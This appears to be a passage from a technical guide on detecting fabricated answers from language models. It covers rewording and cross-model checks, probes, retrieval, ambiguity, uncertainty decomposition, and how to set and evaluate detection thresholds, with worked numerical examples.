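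These results come largely from multiple-choice questions or reasoning problems, so they are weak evidence of how often the newest models would repeat an invented date for an obscure library.

### Asking in other words or another language

Changing the wording can expose an error that depends on one prompt. Simhi and colleagues compared the high-certainty errors that different sets of prompts produced on questions people had typed into a search engine. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, 13–27% of the high-certainty errors found with either set appeared with both, compared with 4–10% for errors picked at random. High-certainty errors recur more than chance predicts, but most don't recur with high certainty under other prompts.

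Rewording a question is less useful against a misconception. The answer "Rosa Parks" stayed the same across many different orders of the example questions, and a paraphrase would probably not have changed it. If a question has answer options, shuffling them is a better test than repeating the question unchanged. According to Althoubi, Ding found that shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the original agreement came from an option's position rather than its content.

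Translating the prompt into a second language changes it more thoroughly, but models can still repeat their errors. *FirmCORe* (2026) tested models in two languages on how companies might work together. Gemma 3 12B gave the same wrong answer in both languages for 38.8% of the pairs and two different wrong answers for another 43.3%. Comparing its answers across languages would therefore have revealed just over half of the cases in which the model was wrong both times. Three Qwen models repeated a wrong answer in 21.5–26.2% of the pairs.

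### Asking another model

Two models can share a mistake because they learned from many of the same texts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models using HELM, a public collection of test results. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models choosing wrong options at random on four-option questions would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between more accurate models and slightly higher between models from the same company.

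A second model can still be useful. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions and both wrong on 10%, so both are right on 70%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, they agree on a wrong answer for 6% of all questions. They then agree on 76% of questions, and about 8% of those shared answers are wrong. That is much better than the 20% error rate of either model alone, but agreement is still far from proof that an answer is true.

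A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't show that the group had the knowledge, because 15 random guessers would include at least one right answer on almost 99% of four-option questions.

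Even a unanimous answer can be wrong. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes/no questions about writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every question, each model would have to be wrong 49% of the time to produce that many unanimous errors. It is more likely that the models tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

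However, models don't share all their mistakes. When Simhi and colleagues compared errors on questions that both models in a pair could answer, the overlap was only 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second model is therefore most likely to help when the first has learned the right answer but fails to give it, and least likely to help when both have learned the same popular falsehood.

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), the second model reads the first model's answer and calculates how improbable its tokens are, so it doesn't have to answer the question itself. On MMLU, this measure detected errors better than the first model's entropy in 12 of 15 model pairs. It can flag a confident error if the second model gives the answer a low probability, but not if both models give the same wrong answer a high probability.

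### Looking inside the model

A model's hidden states can contain information that its answers don't reveal. Huang and colleagues trained probes to separate right from wrong answers when the model was confident in both. From the middle layers onwards, the probes had AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.82, whereas agreement between samples was barely better than guessing. Simhi and colleagues also found that probes handled high-certainty errors better than certainty-based methods did.

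The advantage of probes depends on the questions. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94 for probes on the four models where semantic entropy reached at most 0.60. But on three sets of more ordinary questions, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true worked about as well as probing its hidden states. The researchers supplied the answers in this experiment, so the results may not hold for answers that a model writes itself.

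Probes can fail badly on questions unlike those they were trained on. When Cho and colleagues trained probes only on TruthfulQA, the probes' average AUROC on three other datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger models. A developer who wants to use a probe therefore needs varied examples with known answers.

### Checking an outside source

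An outside source can correct an error that every model shares. Some systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Ganesh and colleagues tried it with Wikipedia on two benchmarks. More answers became both correct and stable, but many stable errors turned into varying answers because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents.

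In one example, Llama 3 8B Instruct usually gave 1992 as the year a bar owner named Tarracino retired, but the correct year was 1989. Retrieval returned a document with the right year for some paraphrases of the question, and the model then answered 1989, but for other paraphrases it still answered 1992. The chance that two prompts would get the same answer fell from 82% to 45%.

This new instability helps someone checking the answer because it exposes an error that had been stable. But retrieval can also make a correct answer less consistent. On another question, about a boxing trainer, the model had usually been correct until some paraphrases retrieved unrelated documents, and agreement fell from 82% to 49%. When answers change after a search, the user should read the documents rather than just count the answers.

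Opening a source avoids this problem only if the source is independent of the mistake. If many websites have copied the wrong date for a bridge from one another, a search may return the same date that the model learned from them. A newspaper report of the opening or the builders' own records would be better evidence.

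## Answers that vary for reasons other than ignorance

A model's answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous. If a town has a main library and a branch, and someone repeatedly asks when "the library" opened, a model may answer 1911 in half the runs and 1954 in the other half. Both dates may be right, but a user who treats all instability as a sign of fabrication would reject both.

Answers can vary because of the question or the task, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, or because the model lacks knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty. Sampling the same question repeatedly measures the two together. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that this makes uncertainty scores a less reliable guide to errors when questions are ambiguous.

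### Questions with more than one answer

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives "Who is the president of this country?" as a simple example of an ambiguous question. It doesn't specify the country or year, so even a model that could name every president would have no way to pick the right one. Ambiguity is harder to spot in a question about the lowest number on the FM dial, which has more than one answer because the FM band differs between countries.

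Some clear questions have several right answers. A model asked to name a river in France might say the Loire, the Seine and the Rhône in three runs. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model that knows the answer can also vary its wording among equally correct phrasings. In tests of Gemma 3 12B, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that correct answers had higher uncertainty scores when a question allowed several answers than when it allowed one. The higher scores made these correct answers harder to distinguish from wrong ones.

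In the same tests, however, answers to ambiguous questions had lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers, because the model often settled on one reading and answered confidently. A stable answer therefore doesn't show that the question was clear. If a model always takes "the library" to mean the main library, ten runs will agree and the user won't learn that the question could also have meant the branch.

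### Slips, searches and scoring

A model that can do every step of a calculation may still reach different totals when it repeats the calculation. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it will reach the right answer in about 67% of runs. The wrong totals vary with where the slip happened, so they look like guesses if only the final answers are recorded.

Systems that search the web add another source of variation, because they may retrieve different pages in different runs. In Ganesh and colleagues' retrieval experiment, for example, paraphrases brought up different documents. The pages may also contradict one another. *Measuring LLM Self-consistency* (Jacomy and Borra, 2024) tested Google's Gemini on little-known people, and some replies noted that websites gave different birth dates or that several people had the same name.

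Sometimes the answers agree and only the scoring separates them. Hou and colleagues asked when the world's population reached 7 billion. A program that compares text would treat "December 2017" and a full sentence giving the same date as two answers. (The date is about six years too late, but the model gave it consistently.)

### How answers change when the question is reworded

In their main experiment, Jacomy and Borra asked seven models, at or near a temperature of 0, for the birth dates of 128 people who have Wikipedia articles. They made 32 wordings of one prompt by switching five small details on or off, such as writing "day" instead of "date". They measured consistency as the chance that two randomly chosen replies match. Complete replies matched only 35.9% of the time on average, partly because the models put different text around the same date. When the researchers compared only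 the dates, GPT-4 was the most consistent model, at 70.5%.

GPT-4's dates were right 54.4% of the time overall, but 90.8% when all 32 dates it gave for a person agreed. Ignorance probably caused much of the instability, since consistency rose with the number of people who had viewed a person's article (a correlation of 0.72). But some of the varying answers reflected partial knowledge. ChatGPT gave five birth dates for the musician Jon Micah Sumrall, all between October 1977 and May 1980, while Wikipedia gives October 1980. The exact days look invented, but the model had evidently learned roughly when he was born.

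Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions. The researchers kept a paraphrase only if it shared less than 80% of its words with the original, GPT-4.1-mini judged that the two had the same meaning, and a smaller model found that each version entailed the other. Every model answered each version once with greedy decoding. For the factual questions, a panel of models labelled the answers correct, incorrect or not attempted.

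Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, but the labels on individual questions changed more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right on 38.3% in the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across all wordings. Yet the majority label differed from the original label on 14% of the questions, and 30% received more than one label. Across all models and datasets, these two figures reached 23% and 48%.

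The labels only partly show how the answers changed. Qwen3 1.7B received mixed labels on 47% of the SimpleQA questions, although fewer than 1% of its answers were right, so most of those changes must have been between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. As with any correctness scoring, changes from one wrong answer to another don't show up.

Some paraphrases probably changed the question too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with about eight paraphrases each, people agreed with the equivalence checks 92% of the time. If the other 8% of paraphrases altered the problem, about half the sets would contain at least one that did. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also judged equivalent. The share of problems on which a model's majority label differed from its original one fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4%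 for GPT-4.1-mini, but hardly changed for the smallest models. Bad paraphrases may therefore explain a good part of the small instability of strong models, but not the much larger instability of weak ones.

The GSM8K results also fit a pattern of occasional slips. GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7% across all wordings, but its majority answers were right 93.6% of the time, so the majority answer was often right even when the answer to one wording was wrong. Six Qwen3 models became more accurate and more consistent on average when they reasoned at length, though they still changed some answers.

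In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) define hallucination as instability across paraphrases. Like the Oxford group's definition of confabulation, it leaves out invented answers that never vary. It also counts a model as hallucinating if the model has learned a date but retrieves it only under some wordings. They use greedy decoding and measure stability as the share of answers that match the most common one. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored 23.8%. Its score rose to 55.9% after they removed 32% of its parameters and retrained it to imitate a larger model.

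That gain didn't carry over to Flouro and Chadwick's test of 50 factual prompts with ten paraphrases each, where stability fell from 44% to 23%. On 50 mathematics problems it rose only from 30% to 32%, and they say the original model had varied the format of its answers. When asked for the largest planet, the original model gave answers that included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, while the compressed model was more consistent but wrong, answering "the sun" six times out of ten. Flouro and Chadwick work for a company developing the compression method and have a patent pending, so the large gain needs an independent test on bigger models.

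In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause errors, rewarding it when DeepSeek-V3 judged that a paraphrase kept the question's meaning but led another model to a wrong answer. They then tested eight models on questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording. On the SimpleQuestions set, a single paraphrase led GPT-5 to a wrong answer 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five paraphrases did so 26% of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40% and 87%.

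These rates describe hard cases, so they overestimate how often an ordinary rewording would change an answer. On TruthfulQA, one paraphrase from the trained writer led Llama 3.1 8B to answer wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 34% for the same writer before training. Testing only questions that the model first answered correctly also includes lucky guesses, which are likely to become wrong answers under any new wording.

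### When only some wordings produce the right answer

Faghih and colleagues say a model has latent knowledge of a fact if it answers correctly in at least one wording. They argue that chance is an unlikely explanation for a correct answer when there are thousands of possible answers, as with the capital of France. Philosophers traditionally define knowledge as justified true belief, and most now deny that being right by luck counts as knowledge. Jacomy and Borra disagree with Faghih and colleagues because they apply this standard to models, with consistency as the justification. GPT-4 passes their test for Steve Jobs's birthday, which it gave correctly in all 32 wordings. If it had been right in only some of them, they would have attributed the correct answers to luck.

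A model is more likely to guess the right answer by luck when there are fewer plausible answers. If it guesses independently in each of nine wordings, it has only a 2% chance of guessing the right date out of 365 at least once, but a 37% chance of guessing the right year out of 20. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) tested how often guessing can succeed by listing the most common answers to each type of question in a dataset's training set. On 128 factual questions, a long enough list included the right answer more often than the same number of samples from a model. But the test allowed up to 1,000 attempts, so its result is a weaker objection to a study with about nine wordings.

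*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the fact after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. It "knows" the fact if it can answer four questions about it. Two ask in one direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two in the other, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club. The model answers each question eight times at a temperature of 1, and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A pass is therefore much less likely to be luck than a single right answer is.

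GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third without reasoning first. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages but could directly recall only 63% of those. Models designed for reasoning, when allowed to reason, recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. This supports the view that many of the facts the models failed to recall were stored.

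Some of these failures came from the reversed questions, which aren't rewordings because they ask for something different. Calderon and colleagues compared a phrasing close to Wikipedia's with a more natural one and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. This is consistent with Faghih and colleagues, who also found little change in average accuracy. The tests compared whole distributions of scores, so scores for individual facts could have moved in opposite directions without producing a significant difference.

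Some stored facts may never appear in an answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge by whether a model scores right answers above wrong ones. It compares scores based on token probabilities with scores from a probe trained on the model's hidden states. The test used about 1,700 questions, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 1,000 sampled answers per question. Measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on token probabilities, and the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

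For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The probe still ranked both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Some of these successes may be luck, especially where the samples contained few different wrong answers. The study used only one wording per question, so the model might have produced some of these answers if the questions had been worded differently.

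Yu and colleagues tried to train a model to be more consistent, and their results bear on the dispute. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their difficult paraphrases and tested it on eight paraphrases of each question by another writer. The share of SimpleQuestions items it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6% to 18%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 42% to 36%. If one right answer always meant knowledge, the training would have made the model more consistent but also made it forget some facts. The fall could be explained equally well by the model making fewer lucky guesses.

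A developer deciding whether to add training text or improve recall needs to know whether the model has stored a fact. If the model answers correctly for only one of nine wordings of a question, that answer is of little help to a user, who can't tell which answer is right. A tester with an answer key can repeat that wording to check whether the model just guessed correctly. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each run would almost never be right in five runs out of eight.

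### Separating disagreement within and between wordings

When the tester has no answer key, the pattern of disagreement can still narrow down the cause. The tester sends several equivalent wordings of the question, each several times at a temperature above zero, and groups the answers by meaning. The total disagreement is the chance that two answers differ when each comes from a randomly chosen wording. Part of it arises within wordings and the rest between them:

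within = average over wordings of (1 − Σ pₖ²)

total = 1 − Σ p̄ₖ²

between = total − within.

Here pₖ is the share of one wording's answers that fall in group k, and p̄ₖ is the average of that share across all wordings. This does for a single question what separating run error from wording effects does for a whole test.

Suppose a question has four wordings. If a model guesses evenly among the same five dates for each wording, the disagreement within wordings and the total disagreement are both 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.80, so none of the disagreement is between wordings. If the model always answers 1911 to three of the wordings and 1908 to the fourth, the disagreement within wordings is zero. The total is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375, all of it between wordings.

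| Answers to four wordings | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses spread evenly over the same five dates in every wording | 0.80 | 0 |
| An ambiguous question, with two dates split evenly in every wording | 0.50 | 0 |
| One date in three wordings, always another in the fourth | 0 | 0.375 |
| Five dates spread evenly in three wordings, always one of them in the fourth | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| A different date for each wording, the same in every run | 0 | 0.75 |

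A large between-wording part shows that the answer depends on the phrasing, but not which phrasing to trust. In the fourth row, the one consistent wording may resemble the article the model learned the date from, or it may contain a phrase that misleads the model.

Ambiguity and guessing can produce the same split. A model that guesses evenly between two dates also gives 0.50 and 0, and a question that could refer to five libraries could give 0.80 and 0. The size of the within-wording part doesn't show which one is the cause, because a question can have any number of readings and a model can guess among any number of dates.

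The last row shows why the temperature matters. With greedy decoding, a model that has not learned the date could still produce this row by giving a different guess for each wording. In the paraphrase studies that used greedy decoding, a changed answer may therefore reflect either unreliable recall or ignorance.

Small samples also exaggerate the between-wording part. With five runs per wording, the formulas would on average give 0.64 and 0.12 for the guesses in the first row, instead of 0.80 and 0. To correct this, the tester can use the share of differing pairs among separate answers to the same wording as the within part. For the between part, the tester can subtract the within part from the share of differing pairs among answers to different wordings, then multiply the result by (W − 1)/W, where W is the number of wordings. When one wording out of four always gets a different answer from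 the other three, half of the pairs from different wordings disagree, which gives 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375 as before.

### Choosing the next test

If most of the disagreement is between wordings, the tester should first check that the wording that gets different answers asks the same question as the others. Changing one phrase at a time can show which phrase affects the answers. For the other patterns of disagreement, the tester can change one condition and repeat the runs.

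| Possible cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | Specify one reading, such as the branch library | The answers agree for each reading |
| Several right answers | Accept any answer on a list from a reliable source | All the answers are on the list |
| Different search results | Put the same saved documents in every prompt | The answers agree |
| Answer format or scoring | Ask for a fixed format or less detail | The answers agree |
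| Slips in long reasoning | Have a program do the arithmetic | The totals agree |

The clarified question must leave out the suspected answer. The list of acceptable answers has to come from outside the model, because otherwise any date the model invents would count as acceptable. Giving the model the same saved documents in every run shows only whether the search caused the variation. If a saved page has the wrong date, the model may repeat it every time.

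A fixed format such as year-month-day can hide rough knowledge, because a model that knows only the approximate year of a person's birth may give a different date in every run. Asking for the decade instead can distinguish rough knowledge from none.

### Clarifying questions automatically

Hou and colleagues automate the test for ambiguity with a method called input clarification ensembling. One model writes several clarifications of a question, each specifying a possible reading. Another model then answers each clarified question ten times at a temperature of 0.5. The method splits the entropy of all the answers into two parts:

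total entropy = I(Y; C) + average entropy for each clarification.

The mutual information I(Y; C) between the answer Y and the clarification C measures how much the answers depend on the clarification, and estimates the uncertainty due to ambiguity. The remaining entropy estimates the uncertainty due to the model.

Suppose one clarification specifies the main library and another the branch. If the model always answers 1911 for the main library and 1954 for the branch, the total entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and all of it comes from ambiguity. If the model spreads its guesses evenly over the same five dates for both libraries, the total is ln 5, or 1.61, and none of it comes from ambiguity. The calculation resembles the split by wording, but it can distinguish these two cases because a clarification specifies which library the question is about and a paraphrase does not.

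On 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that labels ambiguous questions, the method detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.72. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. Semantic entropy, which doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, reached 0.55. When the clarifications came from the dataset instead, the method's AUROC rose to 0.90, so the main difficulty was finding the possible readings. Some readings become apparent only after someone has read the relevant Wikipedia pages.

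The estimated ambiguity also depends on what the answering model knows. If the model gives 1 January 1900 for both libraries, clarifying the question doesn't change the answer, so the estimate is zero even though the question is ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) criticises answer-based methods for this dependence and proposes measuring how widely the possible interpretations spread, without generating any answers. This takes less computation and lets a system ask the user which library they mean before it answers.

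## Setting a threshold and testing the fabrication check

The tester picks a threshold for the instability score and treats every answer that reaches it as suspect. Suppose the score is the number of new answers, out of ten, that disagree with the one the user received. The tester might flag an answer if at least four disagree. Whether four is a good choice depends on how common fabrication is and how harmful it is to miss a fabrication or flag an answer that isn't one, so the tester first needs a set of answers already labeled as fabricated or not.

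### Collecting and labelling answers

The answers should come from the intended use. If people will ask a chatbot about local buildings, a general trivia benchmark has the wrong mix of easy and obscure questions. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue that subject experts should help from the start. In their case study, they wrote the medical questions themselves and a physician supplied only the diagnoses. They concluded that measures built without early expert involvement lack validity.

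Someone then compares each answer with an outside source, such as a newspaper archive. As in the published tests, wrong answers have to be counted as fabricated. The tester should decide in advance how to count borderline cases. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared programs and language models that look for false references in bibliographies, and the top-ranked checker changed depending on whether a real paper listed with the wrong conference counted as a false reference.

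Automatic labels can distort the test. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares labels based on word overlap with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed much better with human annotators. On one set of questions, perplexity seemed to detect Mistral 7B's errors with an AUROC of 0.85 under the overlap labels, but 0.58 under GPT-4o-mini's. Repeating the sentences in each answer raised the AUROC under the overlap labels to 0.96 without changing the facts. Both labelling methods also counted refusals as errors, which a tester looking for fabrication should avoid.

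The tester uses one part of the labelled set to choose the threshold and keeps the rest for a single final test. All the answers to a question, however the question is worded, belong in the same part. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) shows that splitting them between the parts can inflate the results of a check that scores individual answers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends the harder test of tuning on one dataset and evaluating on another.

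### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose the test set has 1,000 answers, of which 100 are fabricated. The check flags 70 of these and 135 of the 900 sound answers, so its detection rate is 70% and its false alarm rate is 15%. Only 70 of the 205 flagged answers are fabricated. If fabrication is rarer and the two rates stay the same, the check will flag fewer fabricated answers but about as many sound ones, so a smaller share of its flags will be correct.

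| | 10% fabricated | 2% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated answers flagged | 70 of 100 | 14 of 20 |
| Sound answers flagged | 135 of 900 | 147 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 34% | 9% |
| Unflagged answers that are fabricated | 30 of 795 (3.8%) | 6 of 839 (0.7%) |

The share of flags that are right is called precision. With detection rate d, false alarm rate f and a fabricated share π,

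precision = dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)].

A published precision therefore means little without the share of wrong answers in the test set. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports a precision of 85% for a detector that flags 57% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, on a test set with three wrong answers for every right one. If one answer in ten were wrong, its precision would be 18%.

Kim and colleagues make the same calculation for reference checkers. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of false references and wrongly flagged 15% of real ones. Its precision would be 72% if 30% of references were false, but 11% if 2% were false, the rate they consider realistic for a conference. At that rate, roughly nine of every ten flagged references would be real.

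The overall figures can also hide large differences between groups of questions. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers concern famous buildings and half concern obscure ones:

| | Famous buildings | Obscure buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated answers flagged | 3 of 10 | 67 of 90 |
| Sound answers flagged | 25 of 490 | 110 of 410 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 38% |
| Unflagged answers that are fabricated | 1.5% | 7.1% |

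Someone asking about an obscure building should trust an unflagged answer much less than the overall 3.8% suggests. The detection rate for famous buildings is based on only ten fabricated answers and has a 95% interval of 7% to 65%, so the tester would have to label more fabricated answers about famous buildings before reporting it. Differences between subjects can be even larger. In *HalluScan* (2026), the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 2.5% for common-sense questions to 93% for scientific ones. Recent facts also need their own group, because Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers from 2021 to 2023, but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025.

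### Choosing the threshold from the costs

A lower threshold catches more fabricated answers but also raises more false alarms. The table compares three thresholds for the 1,000 answers. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors, counting a false alarm as 1 and a missed fabrication as 2, 5 or 20, depending on how much worse it is.

| Flag if at least | Fabricated answers caught | False alarms | Miss costs 2 | Miss costs 5 | Miss costs 20 |
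|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 disagree | 50 | 45 | 145 | 295 | 1,045 |
| 4 of 10 disagree | 70 | 135 | 195 | 285 | 735 |
| 2 of 10 disagree | 80 | 315 | 355 | 415 | 715 |

Each threshold is the cheapest for one of the three costs. Lowering the threshold from four disagreements to two catches 10 more fabricated answers but also raises 180 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra fabrication caught, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 18 times as much as a false alarm. The engineer C. K. Chow analysed this kind of trade-off in 1970. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applies an explicit cost model to support tickets and uses agreement between predictors as a measure of confidence.

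The best threshold also changes with the base rate. If only 2% of answers are fabricated and each miss carries a penalty of 5, the total penalty is 177 with a threshold of four disagreements, 99 with a threshold of seven, and 100 with no check. An improvement of one point hardly justifies the sampling.

When nobody can quantify the harm from a miss, the tester can instead set a limit on the error rate among unflagged answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) chooses the threshold so that the upper confidence bound on that rate stays within the limit. In the example, 3.8% of unflagged answers are fabricated, but the upper 95% bound is about 5%, so the check would fail a 4% limit even though the estimate is below it.

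### How stable errors limit detection

Suppose 15 of the 100 fabricated answers come out the same in all ten new samples. They score zero, as the best-known facts do. A threshold of one disagreement would miss them, and lowering it to zero would flag every answer. The detection rate therefore can't exceed 85%, or in general 1 − s, where s is the share of fabricated answers that never vary.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) measured how much such errors matter for four models on three sets of factual questions. The researchers took three samples per question and called an error repeated if at least two of the wrong answers matched. Repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of all errors. Disagreement between samples had AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.55 for detecting repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 for other errors. The researchers note that part of this gap is built in, because agreement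 also defines the two groups. With other measures of how much the answers varied, the gap was smaller but still 0.08 to 0.29.

The overall AUROC is the average of the two groups' values, weighted by each group's share of errors. For the model LLaDA on TriviaQA, 77% of errors were repeated, so the overall value was 0.77 × 0.51 + 0.23 × 0.96 = 0.61. For another model, Dream, only 30% were repeated, which gives 0.30 × 0.51 + 0.70 × 0.88 = 0.77. Dream's overall value was higher because a larger share of its errors were the kind that sampling can find, even though the check was no better at detecting either kind.

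### Comparing the check with cheaper signals

Sampling ten extra answers is worthwhile only if the tester learns more from them than from a method that takes less work. In the buildings example, randomly flagging 205 answers about obscure buildings would catch about 37 fabricated ones. The check catches 70 with the same number of flags, so it adds information beyond a building's popularity.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing: Five Ways to Fool Yourself* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives a good account of how such comparisons go wrong, and several of its examples are the researchers' own mistakes. They wanted to know when a small model should pass a question to a larger one, and used a simple version of semantic entropy, based on ten samples, as the signal.

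On artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. A rule that multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations did about as well, at 0.84 and 0.83, without running any model. The researchers had accepted the semantic entropy result as a success before they tried this rule. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, semantic entropy reached 0.87, while the number of calculation steps in the official solution reached only 0.65. The samples therefore contained information beyond difficulty on GSM8K, and a second set of 150 problems gave nearly the same result.

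The table compares these results with those from *The Illusion of Progress*, which are averages over three sets of factual questions. All values are AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Answer length | Question difficulty | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 0.77 | 0.67 | | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B, factual questions | 0.73 | 0.69 | | 0.64 |
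| Gemma 3 1B, GSM8K | 0.87 | | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3, artificial arithmetic | 0.83, 0.87 | | 0.84, 0.83 | 0.43, 0.43 |

No low-compute signal works best in every case, so a tester has to compare them all on the same questions. Answer length is probably the least useful signal for dates and names. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that read chest X-rays, length had an AUROC of 0.78 overall but 0.45 on short, targeted questions, where the answers were all about equally long.

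Pishehvar and colleagues' other controls also apply to fabrication checks. Their two arithmetic runs on the same 96 problems differed by 0.037 through sampling alone, so they treat differences below about 0.04 as noise. Results vary more in small pilots, where token confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 on 15 problems, compared with 0.43 on 96.

A signal's usefulness also depends on what it is meant to predict. On GSM8K, semantic entropy predicted whether the small model was wrong (0.87) better than whether the larger model would correct it (0.73). On the arithmetic problems, even a perfect choice of when to escalate would have beaten always using the larger model by only 2.1 percentage points, so no signal could have helped much.

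Drawing ten samples per question also cost more than it saved. If a call to the larger model costs 12 times as much as one to the small model, drawing ten samples and escalating 56% of questions costs 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for always calling the larger model. With five samples, the AUROC was almost unchanged, the cost fell to 11.6 units, and accuracy was 52%, compared with 48% for the larger model.

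One method that needs less computation looked up how the larger model had done on similar questions. It predicted that model's success with an AUROC of 0.91 on the arithmetic problems and 0.52 on GSM8K. The researchers had expected this drop because similar problems in the arithmetic set were almost always equally difficult. On GSM8K, the method's decisions at a default threshold of 0.5 were right 73% of the time, whereas never escalating would have been right 80% of the time. The positive results come from small models and one set of mathematics problems, so they are weak evidence of how well sampling detects invented dates.

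### A measure of trust from a single answer

In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) propose a check that needs no repeated answers. They give the same questions to a small "student" model and a much larger "expert". For each common token, they learn how the student's hidden states differ depending on whether the expert produced the same token in the same position. They then estimate, for each token in a new answer, how closely the student is behaving as the expert would. Averages and other summaries of these estimates, together with token probabilities and entropies, make up 15 indicators, and a classifier trained on labelled answers combines them.

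They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers passed and the share of wrong answers caught. The check in the worked example would score (85% + 70%)/2, or about 0.78. On medical multiple-choice questions, a simple classifier using all 15 indicators scored between 0.66 and 0.84 for four student models, compared with 0.60 to 0.82 for each model's best single measure of token confidence. Some of that gain may come from combining several measures rather than from the expert.

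In mathematics, testing on held-out parts of the same data overstated how well the check would work on new problems. When the researchers repeatedly held out part of the data, the 15 indicators scored 0.65 or 0.71, depending on who labelled the answers. When they trained the classifier on one batch of problems and tested it on the next, it scored 0.52 and 0.50, about the same as guessing. They attribute the drop to a different mix of right and wrong answers in the two batches, but a deployed check will meet such changes too.

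Resembling the expert also improves the score, even where the expert is wrong. The measure requires access to the student's hidden states. The experiments don't compare it with a check based on repeated sampling, so they can't show which approach is better. For now, it is a promising addition to token confidence where a developer controls the model and has labelled answers.

### What to do with a flagged answer

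The simplest response is to abstain. In the worked example, the system would then give 795 answers, 96.2% of them sound, and withhold 135 that were right. A report should give both the percentage of sound answers and the number of right answers withheld, because a system that almost never answers can easily have a low error rate.

Looking the answer up is better when a source exists. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about scientists. Detectors based on uncertainty had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.58, while a method that compared the answers with full profiles of the scientists reached 0.99. The comparison was unequal because the second method had access to the facts, but that access is also the advantage of looking an answer up.

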